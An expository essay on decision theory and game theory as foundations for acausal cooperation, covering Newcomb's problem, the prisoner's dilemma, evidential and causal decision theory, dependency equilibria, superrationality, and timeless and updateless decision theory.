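# Game theory and decision theory as foundations for reasoning about acausal interactions

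## What acausal interactions are, and the two classic theories of choice

In an acausal interaction, agents' choices bear on each other's outcomes through prediction or similar reasoning, without causal contact between the choices. The agents send each other no signals or threats and may never learn whether the others exist. An agent is anything that weighs options and picks one, such as a person, a civilisation or a computer program. The subject belongs to both decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires, and game theory, which studies choices whose outcomes also depend on what others choose.

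Suppose a technician runs two copies of a deterministic program on machines in separate rooms and gives both the same input. Each copy must either keep a small prize or send a large one to the other room. The machines are not connected, but either both copies will keep or both will send, because a deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a second case. Two civilisations are too far apart for even light to travel between them. One cares only about reducing suffering and has little suffering left at home. The other cares about art and interesting things and has nearly run out of ways to make its world more interesting, though many creatures there still suffer in ways that would be easy to relieve. Each can do something worth 1 unit by its own values or something worth 100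 by the other's values. If both take the second option, both do far better than if both take the first.

The agents in the technician's rooms cannot influence each other's choices, but a prize still passes from one to the other. Nothing passes between the civilisations, so they have a stake in each other's conduct only because each cares about what happens in places it will never see.

Agents in such a position might benefit one another through acausal trade, in which each acts on predictions of what a distant agent wants and would do in return. For example, a civilisation that values mathematics might conclude that there is probably another somewhere that values gardens, can predict what the first will do, and proves theorems for exactly those strangers it expects to plant gardens. The first civilisation then has a reason to plant some. Planning to cheat would not help, because a civilisation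 that predicts well would foresee the cheating. The partners need not be alike, but each must be able to model the other well.

Evidential cooperation relies only on similarity between agents, so it needs no model of a particular partner. An agent that decides to promote others' values when it can easily do so learns that agents who reason as it does probably decide the same. Oesterheld concludes that, unlike in a trade, an agent has reason to help those who can never help it back, because its choice may correlate with the choices of others who can help it but whom it cannot help. He named the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, after Douglas Hofstadter's word for cooperation among players who know that they reason alike. It is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

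### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest game that raises the problem. Without communicating, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are utilities, and the distances between them matter as well as their order. The standard construction, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), derives them from a player's preferences among lotteries. On a scale that includes payoffs of 0 and 3, a payoff of 2 means the player finds that outcome exactly as good as a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the 3 and a one-third chance of the 0. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, and there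 is no fixed way to convert one player's units into another's. The calculations below don't require this conversion, since each player uses only her own payoffs.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player could move from 0 to 1 by defecting. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, where a player who switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. Two players who each follow this reasoning get 1 each, although both would get 2 if they cooperated.

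For the technician's two programs, the test compares what happens with a case that never occurs, in which one copy changes its choice and the other does not.

### Two formulas for expected utility

The orthodox rule for choice under uncertainty is to take the act with the greatest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Which act this favors depends heavily on whose probabilities are used and what they are conditional on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He mistakenly holds the probability of passing constant when studying would raise it.

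Evidential decision theory (EDT) corrects the mistake with ordinary conditional probabilities. For an act A and possible states of the world S₁, S₂ and so on,

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · u(A & Sᵢ).

An agent who follows EDT chooses the act they would most like to learn they had performed. This works in the student's case, but conditional probabilities also reflect correlations that no act can exploit. For example, one toss of a coin with an unknown bias is evidence about the next toss but has no influence on it.

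Causal decision theory (CDT) therefore replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual. Robert Stalnaker proposed the change in a letter of 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a worked-out version in 1978:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) · u(A & Sᵢ),

where A > Sᵢ stands for "if A were performed, Sᵢ would obtain". Where the act has no influence on the state, the probability of this conditional is simply the probability of the state. The philosopher David Lewis reached the same result by another road. He let each Kᵢ be a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her acts, and defined expected utility as Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · u(Kᵢ & A). The causal facts then sit inside the hypotheses, and the probabilities are ordinary ones that do not shift with the act.

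For most everyday decisions the formulas agree. The student should study under either.

### Newcomb's problem

The two theories lead to different choices in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted she would take both.

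| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right with probability a, whichever choice the agent makes, and let utility equal money. Under EDT, the expected utility of taking one box is 1,000,000a, and that of taking both is 1,000a + 1,001,000(1 − a), or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000a. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box if a is greater than 0.5005, which is only very slightly better than chance. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one box has an expected value of $990,000 and both have an expected value of $11,000.

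The CDT calculation does not use a. The contents of the box are already fixed, and the agent assigns probability p to the money being there. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, which is $1,000 more at every value of p, however good the predictor is.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. On his account, the prediction in Newcomb's problem need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all. The million only has to depend on a process that could have been used to predict the choice, and the obvious one is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what it does. The replica may be a poor one, and the most readily available is another person in the same predicament,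 which here is the other prisoner. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, each player may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other declines her own $1,000, so each player's choice serves as the prediction of the other's.

Lewis also generalised the threshold. If r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, the two theories disagree whenever the predictive process's average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2. For prizes of a thousand and a million, this gives the 0.5005 found above.

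### Playing against a near-copy

The same arithmetic applies to the game with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the other player is a near-copy who acts as the first player does with probability q, whichever act the first player chooses. The evidential values are

- cooperate: 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q;
- defect: 1q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q.

Cooperating has the higher expected value when q exceeds 0.75. Against a perfect copy, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. At q = 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2, and at q = 0.6 these values are reversed. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold. Defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff whatever the other player does, while the other player's cooperation adds 2, so the ratio r is 1/2 and (1 + r)/2 is 0.75.

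The threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If the top payoff rises from 3 to 10, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but EDT favours cooperation only when q is above about 0.91. The player's own choice must also be evidence about what the other player will do. If the other player's reputation convinces her that he will cooperate nine times in ten *whatever she herself does*, she expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.8 from defecting, so EDT and CDT agree that she should defect.

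Whether real strangers meet the standard is a hard factual question. Lewis thought another person might well be a good enough replica when the stakes are as lopsided as a thousand to a million, though he also thought this made no difference to what one should do.

### The causal reply

The case for defecting is strongest when the copy is perfect. The other player is in another room, and nothing the first player does now affects her choice, whether or not she has already made it. Defecting earns the first player 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if she defects. A friend who could see into the other room would therefore advise defecting in both cases. In the CDT formula, if the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1. When q is high, the first player can use her own choice to predict the other player's, but not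 to influence it. Lewis accepted this argument even for partners certain to decide alike, since each would be "ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted".

One-boxers famously taunt causal theorists by asking why they are poor if they are so clever, since causal theorists leave Newcomb's problem with thousands while one-boxers leave with millions. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answered that the two-boxers never had a choice about the million. He argued that it was already unavailable when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally.

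Lewis then tried to show that everyone should accept this answer, but could not, and he called the result a standoff. If a predictor convincingly announced that from now on it would reward whichever choice is irrational under EDT, the announcement would give that choice the best expected news and so make it rational under EDT, which is a contradiction. An evidential theorist can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could knowingly and predictably enrich the irrational, and can still treat the two-boxers' poverty as an argument against them.

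Causal theorists can accept that it may be rational to cultivate in advance a disposition to take one box, while still holding that taking one box is irrational when the time comes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Similarly, someone who knew on Monday that she would be copied on Tuesday could bind herself to cooperate, and the copy would start out with the same commitment. This works through ordinary causation, so it doesn't help two civilisations that have always been apart.

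In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie (1991) attacked the dominance argument itself. He imagined a perfectly symmetric, deterministic universe in which a man faces his mirror-reversed double. When the man throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one too. The man does not cause the second throw, but Leslie held that he can *ensure* it, in the sense that if he were to throw, his double would too. Leslie called this quasi-causing and thought it was as good as causing for getting things done.

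To show the flaw in the argument that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, he replaced the replica with an actor who watches the player and tries to imitate him, occasionally failing. The payoffs are unchanged, so defecting still gives more in each column. But the player should not defect, because the actor will probably defect too. The payoff table alone therefore doesn't justify defecting. The argument also needs the premise that the other player's choice is independent of one's own.

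A causal theorist can agree with all of that. Against a real imitator who succeeds with probability q, CDT gives the same values as EDT, 2q and 3 − 2q. She will say that independence means causal independence, so the premise fails for the actor and holds for the replica. She rejects conditionals like Leslie's "if he were to throw, the double would throw" because, when evaluating an act, she holds fixed everything the act does not cause, including the movement of the double's arm. The two sides disagree about which kind of conditional should guide a choice, and neither example settles that.

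Causal decision theorists also have an example that is awkward for EDT. Suppose a medical condition causes both an illness and a liking for some harmless pleasure. Indulging is then evidence of the illness but does not cause it. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, which looks foolish because abstaining would not improve the person's health. Defenders of EDT reply that the person can already feel the craving, and that once she takes it into account, her act is no further evidence of the illness. This reply is plausible for cravings, but it is less clear what a copy could notice about herself, before she has finished deliberating, that would make her decision uninformative about her twin's. The difference between the cases may matter a good deal, since the illness and the pleasure share a cause outside the person's reasoning, whereas the twins are linked through the reasoning itself.

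Two questions remain open at this point. The first is whether the choices of agents who reason alike or can predict one another are linked by a correlation with a common cause or by the same computation running in two places. The second is what such agents should do once they know of the link and know that the others know of it too.

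## What standard game theory assumes, and the alternatives to it, 1950 to 2018

If agents know that their choices are linked, and each knows that the others know it too, they are playing a game with one another. But the central concept of game theory, the equilibrium that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, treats each player's choice as independent of the others'.

A player in a Nash equilibrium uses the same beliefs about what the others will do to evaluate each of her possible acts. The usual justification is that the players cannot influence one another, so her beliefs about the others should not depend on which act she is considering. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, call this inference a fallacy. Two events may be correlated because they share a cause, so one player's choice can be evidence about another's even though neither affects the other. In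 their example, the two criminals of the original prisoner's dilemma story could form beliefs about each other during a long career of joint crimes, and they need not give up those beliefs when the police put them in separate cells.

The test for an equilibrium also involves acts that nobody performs, since each player asks what she would get if she alone switched. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, states the assumption behind this test: if one player had chosen differently, everyone else would still have acted as they did. This goes beyond the assumption about beliefs, because a player may regard her act as excellent evidence about the others' acts and still hold theirs fixed when she imagines switching, as a causal decision theorist does.

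The players must also know what game they are in. In the simplest models, the list of players, their options and their payoffs are common knowledge, meaning everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. John Harsanyi relaxed this in 1967 by giving each player a private type, which represents her values and circumstances. The players may then not know one another's types, but they still start from the same prior probabilities over them. It's hard to see how two civilisations that have never observed each other would arrive at the same prior.

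Many games have several equilibria, and players need something outside the theory to choose among them. Suppose two friends want to spend an evening together, but one prefers a Bach concert and the other prefers Stravinsky. Both going to Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky. The friends can coordinate by phoning each other or repeating what they did last time, but agents who never interact can't do either.

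Repetition is also the usual way to make cooperation rational in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expects further rounds has a reason to avoid retaliation. This fails if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect then, whatever happened before. A threat to defect in the last round therefore deters nobody in the round before it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both players defect in every round.

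### Correlated equilibrium

In 1974 the economist Robert Aumann introduced an equilibrium that allows the players' actions to depend on each other. A mediator draws a pair of actions at random from a distribution that both players know, and tells each player only her own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying. This can help the players a good deal in some games, such as the following one, where each player may yield or insist.

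| | Other yields | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Insist** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Half the time, the mediator could tell both players to yield. The rest of the time, it could tell one to yield and the other to insist, favouring each player equally often. A player who hears "insist" knows that the other is yielding, so she obeys because insisting gives her 7 and yielding gives her 6. A player who hears "yield" infers that the other is yielding with probability 2/3. Yielding and insisting are then both worth 14/3 to her, so she has no reason to disobey. Each player gets 21/4 on average, compared with 14/3 in the Nash equilibrium where they randomise independently.

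In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whom the mediator tells to cooperate would still get 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player has been told to do. The mediator can therefore never recommend cooperation, and mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. The player learns something about the other's action from her instruction, but she assumes that she would learn nothing about it from her own disobedience.

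### Distant agents in Nash equilibrium

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, worked out what the standard assumptions imply for agents in distant parts of a large universe. His model has n players of various types, and each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. A total utilitarian's utility has this form, because the welfare in each region simply adds to the total. An average utilitarian's does not. Contributions depend on the players' types and not on who the players are. For a player of type t, the expected utility of an act a is then

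EUₜ(a) = uₜₜ(a) + (n − 1) Σₛ P(s | t) · cₛₜ.

Here uₜₜ(a) is how much her act a adds by her own values, P(s | t) is the probability she assigns to another player being of type s, and cₛₜ is how much she expects a player of type s to add by her values.

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium for players who are unsure of one another's types, the players act independently. The act a therefore appears only in the first term, and the second term cancels when a player compares two acts. So in every such equilibrium, each type does whatever best serves its own values at home and ignores everyone else (Treutlein's Proposition 36). This holds however much larger the second term is than the first.

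One of Treutlein's examples shows how this can leave players worse off. There are two equally likely types, and each player can produce either 2 units for each type or 3 units for her own type and nothing for the other. In the only equilibrium, everyone serves her own type, so a player with ten others expects 3 + 10 × 1.5 = 18. If everyone served both types, she would get 2 + 10 × 2 = 22.

### Superrationality

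Douglas Hofstadter presented superrationality in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. He argued that if reasoning settles what one player should do, it must settle it for everyone in the same position. Either all rational players will cooperate or all will defect, and a player who realises this can choose between the two outcomes. As Fourny sets it out, Hofstadter's rule applies to symmetric games, where the players have the same options and payoffs. The rational strategy must be the same for both players, so the outcome lies on the diagonal of the payoff table, and each player picks the strategy with the best diagonal entry. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate and get 2 each instead of 1. In the game of yielding and insisting, both yield and get 6 each, which is more than any mediator could secure for both.

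Hofstadter tested the idea by writing to twenty friends and asking each to choose, without consulting the others, whether to cooperate or defect. Each person's single choice would be used in a pairing with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would score 3 each, two defectors would score 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would score 5 while the cooperator scored 0. Everyone would have scored 57 if all had cooperated and 19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector scored 43 and each cooperator 15. The result suggests that twenty thoughtful people cannot be relied on to reach the same answer, and a superrational player needs some assurance that they will. It doesn't refute a claim about how ideally rational people would choose.

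Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, agrees with the conclusion but finds this kind of argument too quick. Its premise is that players in the same situation act the same way. Mutual defection satisfies this as well as mutual cooperation does, so a standard game theorist who expects both players to defect can accept the premise. The argument also lacks an account of rationality that implies cooperation, and it is unclear how to apply it when the players' situations differ.

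### Constrained maximisation and the fallacy of the twins

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier judged the rationality of dispositions as well as single acts. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act with the best payoff for her. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those she expects to do the same and defects against everyone else. Gauthier argued that a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximiser, as long as people can detect one another's dispositions well enough.

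How well depends on the payoffs and on the company. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and let q be the probability that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for her own kind and lets herself be exploited. All other meetings end in mutual defection. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 used so far,

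- a constrained maximiser expects 1 + rp − (1 − r)q;
- a straightforward maximiser expects 1 + 2rq.

Constrained maximisation does better when p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r. Successful recognition must therefore be more than three times as likely as a mistake if half the population are constrained maximisers, and more than eleven times as likely if only a tenth are.

Critics have mostly questioned whether Gauthier's constrained maximisation is still a theory of rational choice. In the doctoral thesis *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation* (2005), Beckmann tried several ways of making it precise and concluded that each one either reduces to orthodox game theory or conflicts with its basic concepts. Spohn and colleagues complain that Gauthier leaves it unclear when and why one should be a constrained maximiser. The theory is also difficult to apply to acausal interactions, because Gauthier's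 people detect each other's dispositions by meeting, which is a causal process. Two civilisations that never meet would have to predict each other's dispositions instead.

The economist Ken Binmore attacked the appeal to similarity itself, which he called the fallacy of the twins. He accepted that two rational players in a symmetric game may well do the same thing. But a player has to compare all her options, including those she will reject, to find out what is rational. Her likeness to the other player doesn't imply that he would have chosen differently if she had.

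Binmore is right that similarity alone is not enough. Two copies of a program that each toss their own fair coin are alike, yet the output of one is no evidence about the output of the other. An evidential decision theorist can accept this. She needs only the probability of the other player's act conditional on her own, and similarity can make that probability depend on what she does, as it does for the technician's two deterministic programs. Binmore could reply that an agent who is still deliberating has to treat every option as open. This returns to the earlier dispute over conditionals, which a new equilibrium concept cannot settle. But we can use such a concept to state precisely what follows if the players' choices are evidence about each other.

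### Dependency equilibrium

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thought of such a concept in 1982 but put it aside as causal nonsense. At the time he firmly defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He eventually returned to the idea because of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. He could not accept that fully rational players who know the number of rounds must defect in every round, and he decided that the analysis of the single round was wrong.

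Spohn (2007), in an earlier paper also called *Dependency Equilibria*, starts from a joint probability distribution p over the pairs of actions that two players might take. The probabilities stand for the players' beliefs about each other, and neither player needs to randomise. Write p(bₖ | a) for the probability that the other player does bₖ given that the first does a. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for each player, every action a with positive probability satisfies

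Σₖ p(bₖ | a) · u(a, bₖ) ≥ Σₖ p(bₖ | a′) · u(a′, bₖ)

for every alternative a′. The condition for a correlated equilibrium is the same except that it has p(bₖ | a) on both sides. Aumann's player evaluates the alternative with the beliefs that go with her instruction, while Spohn's player evaluates it with the beliefs that go with the alternative.

Suppose, in the prisoner's dilemma, that both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mismatched outcomes has probability 1/8. If a player cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 3/4, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.5. If she defects, the other cooperates with probability 1/4, so defecting also has an expected payoff of 1.5. Because the two acts have equal expected payoffs, the distribution is a dependency equilibrium. The players choose the same act with probability 3/4,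 the same probability at which EDT was indifferent when playing against a near-copy. Spohn found that for any x from 0 to 1 there is a dependency equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability x and expects a payoff of 1 + x.

At x = 1 a technical problem appears. Nobody ever defects, so the probability of the other's cooperating given that one defects has no value, since computing it would mean dividing by zero. Spohn's solution is to approach p through a sequence of distributions in which every action has some positive probability, and to compare the conditional expected utilities in the limit. For mutual cooperation, let the r-th distribution give probability 1 − 1/r to both cooperating and 1/r to both defecting. As r grows, the sequence approaches certain cooperation. At every step after the first, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so mutual cooperation is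 a dependency equilibrium. (Spohn also asks for a positive probability on the mismatched pairs. Giving each of them 1/r² meets this demand once r is large enough and doesn't change the limits.)

The definition only requires that some suitable sequence exist. If the players defected independently, each with probability 1/r, then a player who defected would still expect the other to cooperate, and defecting would be worth 3 in the limit. The equilibrium therefore depends entirely on what a player believes about her partner when she herself defects, which never happens in equilibrium.

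### What the concept permits

Spohn also proved that, in a two-player game, any pair of definite actions that gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. This result resembles the folk theorems for repeated games, which show that a very wide range of outcomes can be an equilibrium when play continues indefinitely.

The proof builds a sequence in which the players take the better pair of actions with probability 1 − 1/r and follow the Nash equilibrium with probability 1/r. In the limit, a player who takes her action from the better pair gets the better payoff. A player who does anything else learns from her own choice that both are following the Nash equilibrium, in which case no action gives her more than the equilibrium payoff. So she cannot expect to gain by departing from the better pair. Actions that have probability zero in the Nash equilibrium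 need a small adjustment, but the reasoning is the same.

Treutlein extended the theorem to any number of players who are unsure of one another's types. In his example with ten other players, serving both types is worth 22 to everyone and the Nash equilibrium is worth 18, so universal cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. With only one other player, universal cooperation is not a dependency equilibrium, at least when players of the same type act alike, because serving both types is worth at most 4 and a player who serves only her own type can expect at least 4.5.

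Spohn and colleagues proved that no player's expected payoff in a dependency equilibrium can fall below her security level, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma that level is 1. But equilibria at the security level may be absurd. In one of their examples, two players get 2 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. If each is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does, both expect 0 from either option, and this is a dependency equilibrium.

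Dependency equilibrium permits cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but does not predict it, because mutual defection, like every Nash equilibrium, is also a dependency equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues note that cooperation becomes the only rational choice if the players must pick an equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for everyone. When several equilibria meet this condition, the players still have to choose among them, and Treutlein uses bargaining theory to address this choice.

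Dependency equilibrium also requires all players to share the same beliefs about what each will do given what the others do, which is one of the standard assumptions that fit distant agents worst. Treutlein considers it too restrictive unless something like repeated interaction or agents simulating each other produces the shared beliefs. He adopts it only as a starting point.

### Translucent players, magical thinking and perfect prediction

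Other theorists have modeled the dependence in different ways. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass (2018) assume that players are translucent, meaning that each player believes the others might find out and respond if she switched strategies. Suppose two players expect each other to cooperate, and each thinks that a switch to defection would leak with probability α and make the other defect too. Cooperating is worth 2 and switching is worth 3 − 2α, so cooperation is stable if α is at least 1/2. The model suits people who may unintentionally reveal what they plan to do, but because a leak is a causal process, it is a poor model of agents who can't affect each other.

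Brendan Daley and Philipp Sadowski (2017) model what psychologists call magical thinking, in which a player chooses as if her own act made the other player more likely to do the same. She assigns probability α to the other player copying her and otherwise treats his choice as independent. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, she cooperates when α is greater than 1/2. Daley and Sadowski aim to describe how people actually play. The value of α is part of the player's psychology and may have no basis in the world. Spohn and colleagues take care to distinguish magical thinking from their own concept, dependency equilibrium, in which players need not believe that they influence each other.

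Fourny instead assumes perfect prediction. In his model, the players are rational and correctly anticipate each other in every possible world, including those in which they choose differently. This lets him extend superrationality to asymmetric games, as long as no player is indifferent between any two outcomes.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **E** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
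| **F** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The Nash equilibrium is F with C, which gives the first player 5 and the second player 6. Fourny's method repeatedly removes outcomes that give a player less than she could guarantee herself. The first player can secure 5 by choosing F, and the second can secure 3 by choosing C. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much: D with A, F with B, and F with C. Among these, the first player can secure 6 by choosing D, and the second can secure 8 by choosing A. Only D with A gives both players at least that much, so it is the solution, and both do better than in the Nash equilibrium.

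Some games have no solution of this kind, but when one exists, it is unique, no other outcome is better for both players, and in symmetric games it agrees with Hofstadter's rule. Fourny therefore gets at most one solution where Spohn gets many, but he needs a much stronger assumption. He points out that the players' predictions need not be perfect, because players who only believe their predictions are perfect will choose the same way. This helps explain behaviour, but it is less useful to an agent who wants to know whether her distant partner will in fact cooperate.

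### What could link the choices

Spohn himself explains the dependence causally. An agent's beliefs and desires cause her act, and two players' states of mind can influence each other long before either acts. Those states are then a common cause of both acts, and neither player has to believe that her act influences the other's. Spohn and colleagues discuss the objection that causal decision theory treats an act as an outside intervention, cut off from its normal causes, so no common cause can affect it. They reply that a theory of choice cannot ignore that beliefs and desires cause actions.

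Spohn raised the remaining doubt in an imagined dialogue with a defender of the orthodox view. The defender grants that the two players' decisions may have become entangled, then asks why one of them should not break the entanglement, defect, and leave the other to her illusion. Spohn calls this the hardest question of all. He admits that a player who breaks a joint commitment seems to harm only the other player. In the end he insists only that the players *may* see their decisions as entangled and that cooperation is then rational. The defender's question is the dominance argument in another form, so a committed two-boxer has little reason to give way.

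The causal explanation also requires a shared past, such as a criminal career, which distant civilisations don't have. Treutlein attributes the dependence between their decisions to their use of similar decision procedures in similar situations. He suggests that this dependence may be logical, which would require no common cause, or that the shared procedure may itself count as an abstract common cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky had put forward an idea close to the second interpretation in 2010.

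## Timeless and updateless decision theory, 2006 to 2013

In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher argued that an act can be a means to an end it does not cause. A player in Newcomb's problem may take one box for the sake of the million, even though taking it does not put the money there. Leslie had made a similar claim about the man whose double throws a stone whenever he does. Anyone who accepts such links needs a rule to distinguish them from useless correlations, such as the one between the harmless pleasure and the illness.

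Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), both from 2009, supply such a rule. In both, a choice is the output of a computation, and an agent considers everything that depends on that output. The theories developed on LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Yudkowsky, who works on AI, wanted a theory that a program able to rewrite itself would have no reason to abandon.

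### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky summarized TDT in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and a long paper followed in 2010. The theory builds on causal graphs, in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to calculate an act's effects from such a graph by cutting the arrows that lead into the act's node, setting the node to that act, and working out what changes downstream. This gives a precise version of CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's earlier state of mind influences both her act and the prediction. Cutting the arrow into her act leaves the prediction unchanged, so she takes both boxes.

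Yudkowsky argued that these graphs leave out the results of computations. Suppose a calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both about to multiply 123 by 456. We know exactly how each was set up, but we haven't worked out the answer. In a standard causal graph, once we know all the causes of two variables, learning one gives us no information about the other unless one influences the other. Yet if we learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, we can be confident that the one on Venus does too. The displays must share some factor we don't know, and the only candidate is the answer to the multiplication. Yudkowsky therefore gave the answer its own node, with arrows to both displays.

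An agent's choice is also the answer to a calculation. In TDT, she intervenes on the node for that answer and not on the node for her physical act. Let C be the output of her decision computation and let O₁, O₂ and so on be the possible outcomes. The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = Σᵢ P([C = A] > Oᵢ) · u(Oᵢ),

where > marks a counterfactual, as in the formula for CDT. The effects of the intervention reach her own act, the acts of her copies, and any prediction that someone made by running the same computation.

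Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's computation and reads the result correctly with probability a. The node for C then has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction, which determines what is in the opaque box. The box contains the million with probability a if she sets C to "one box" and with probability 1 − a if she sets C to "both". Each choice therefore has the same value as under EDT, and she takes one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

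TDT agrees with CDT, however, that the agent should take the harmless pleasure. The medical condition does not depend on her computation, so she cannot change it by intervening on the output. She also conditions on what she knows about her computation's starting state, including her craving, much as defenders of EDT propose. Likewise, if a predictor knows only that most people from her home town take one box, its prediction does not depend on her computation, and under TDT she should take both boxes.

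Yudkowsky explained in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) that a TDT agent may even recalculate facts she already knows. If a known fact is downstream of her output, she works out what it would have been if the output had been different. This matters in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who is an excellent judge of character finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $100 when they arrive. Once in town, a man who follows CDT or EDT has no reason to pay, since he already knows that he is safe. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert. A TDT agent would pay, because he reasons that the rescue depended on a prediction of his choice, so he would not be in town if he were going to refuse.

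In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky argued that, for a large class of problems, a causal or evidential agent who could rewrite herself would choose to imitate a timeless one. He limited his main claim to problems in which an agent's payoff depends only on what she decides, not on how she reaches the decision. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor rewards anyone who takes one box, whatever her reasons.

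But Yudkowsky could not say in general how to draw the graph. He listed several hard cases, including computations whose correlation with the agent's is uncertain and computations that reason about the agent's without simulating it exactly. A distant civilisation would probably fall into one of these groups. Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) also dealt with which computations depend on the agent's choice. Functional decision theory has since replaced TDT, according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Timeless Decision Theory*.

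### Updateless decision theory

A few days before Yudkowsky's summary appeared, the computer engineer Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He doubted that TDT would be published soon, so he combined ideas from the discussions on LessWrong with some of his own.

Dai's agent is a program S. Its input X contains all of its memories and observations, and its output Y is its decision. The world is also a program. Since the agent may not know which one, it considers a list of programs P₁, P₂ and so on, each of which may run S at one or more points. The agent has preferences about the execution histories of these programs, meaning everything that happens as they run.

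The agent decides by considering what would follow logically if S returned a particular output on input X. Every program that runs S on X would continue with that output. A program that runs a different procedure S′ on X would do the same if S′ always gives the same result as S. If a third procedure always returns the first bit of S's output, the agent's choice also determines what that procedure returns. The technician's two copies are the simplest case, because both run S on the same input.

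McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short note, gave formal definitions. Let E be a list of execution histories, one for each world program, and let U(E) be its utility. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that the programs would have these histories if S returned Y on input X. The agent calculates

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

for every possible Y and returns the output with the highest value. Dai called M the agent's mathematical intuition.

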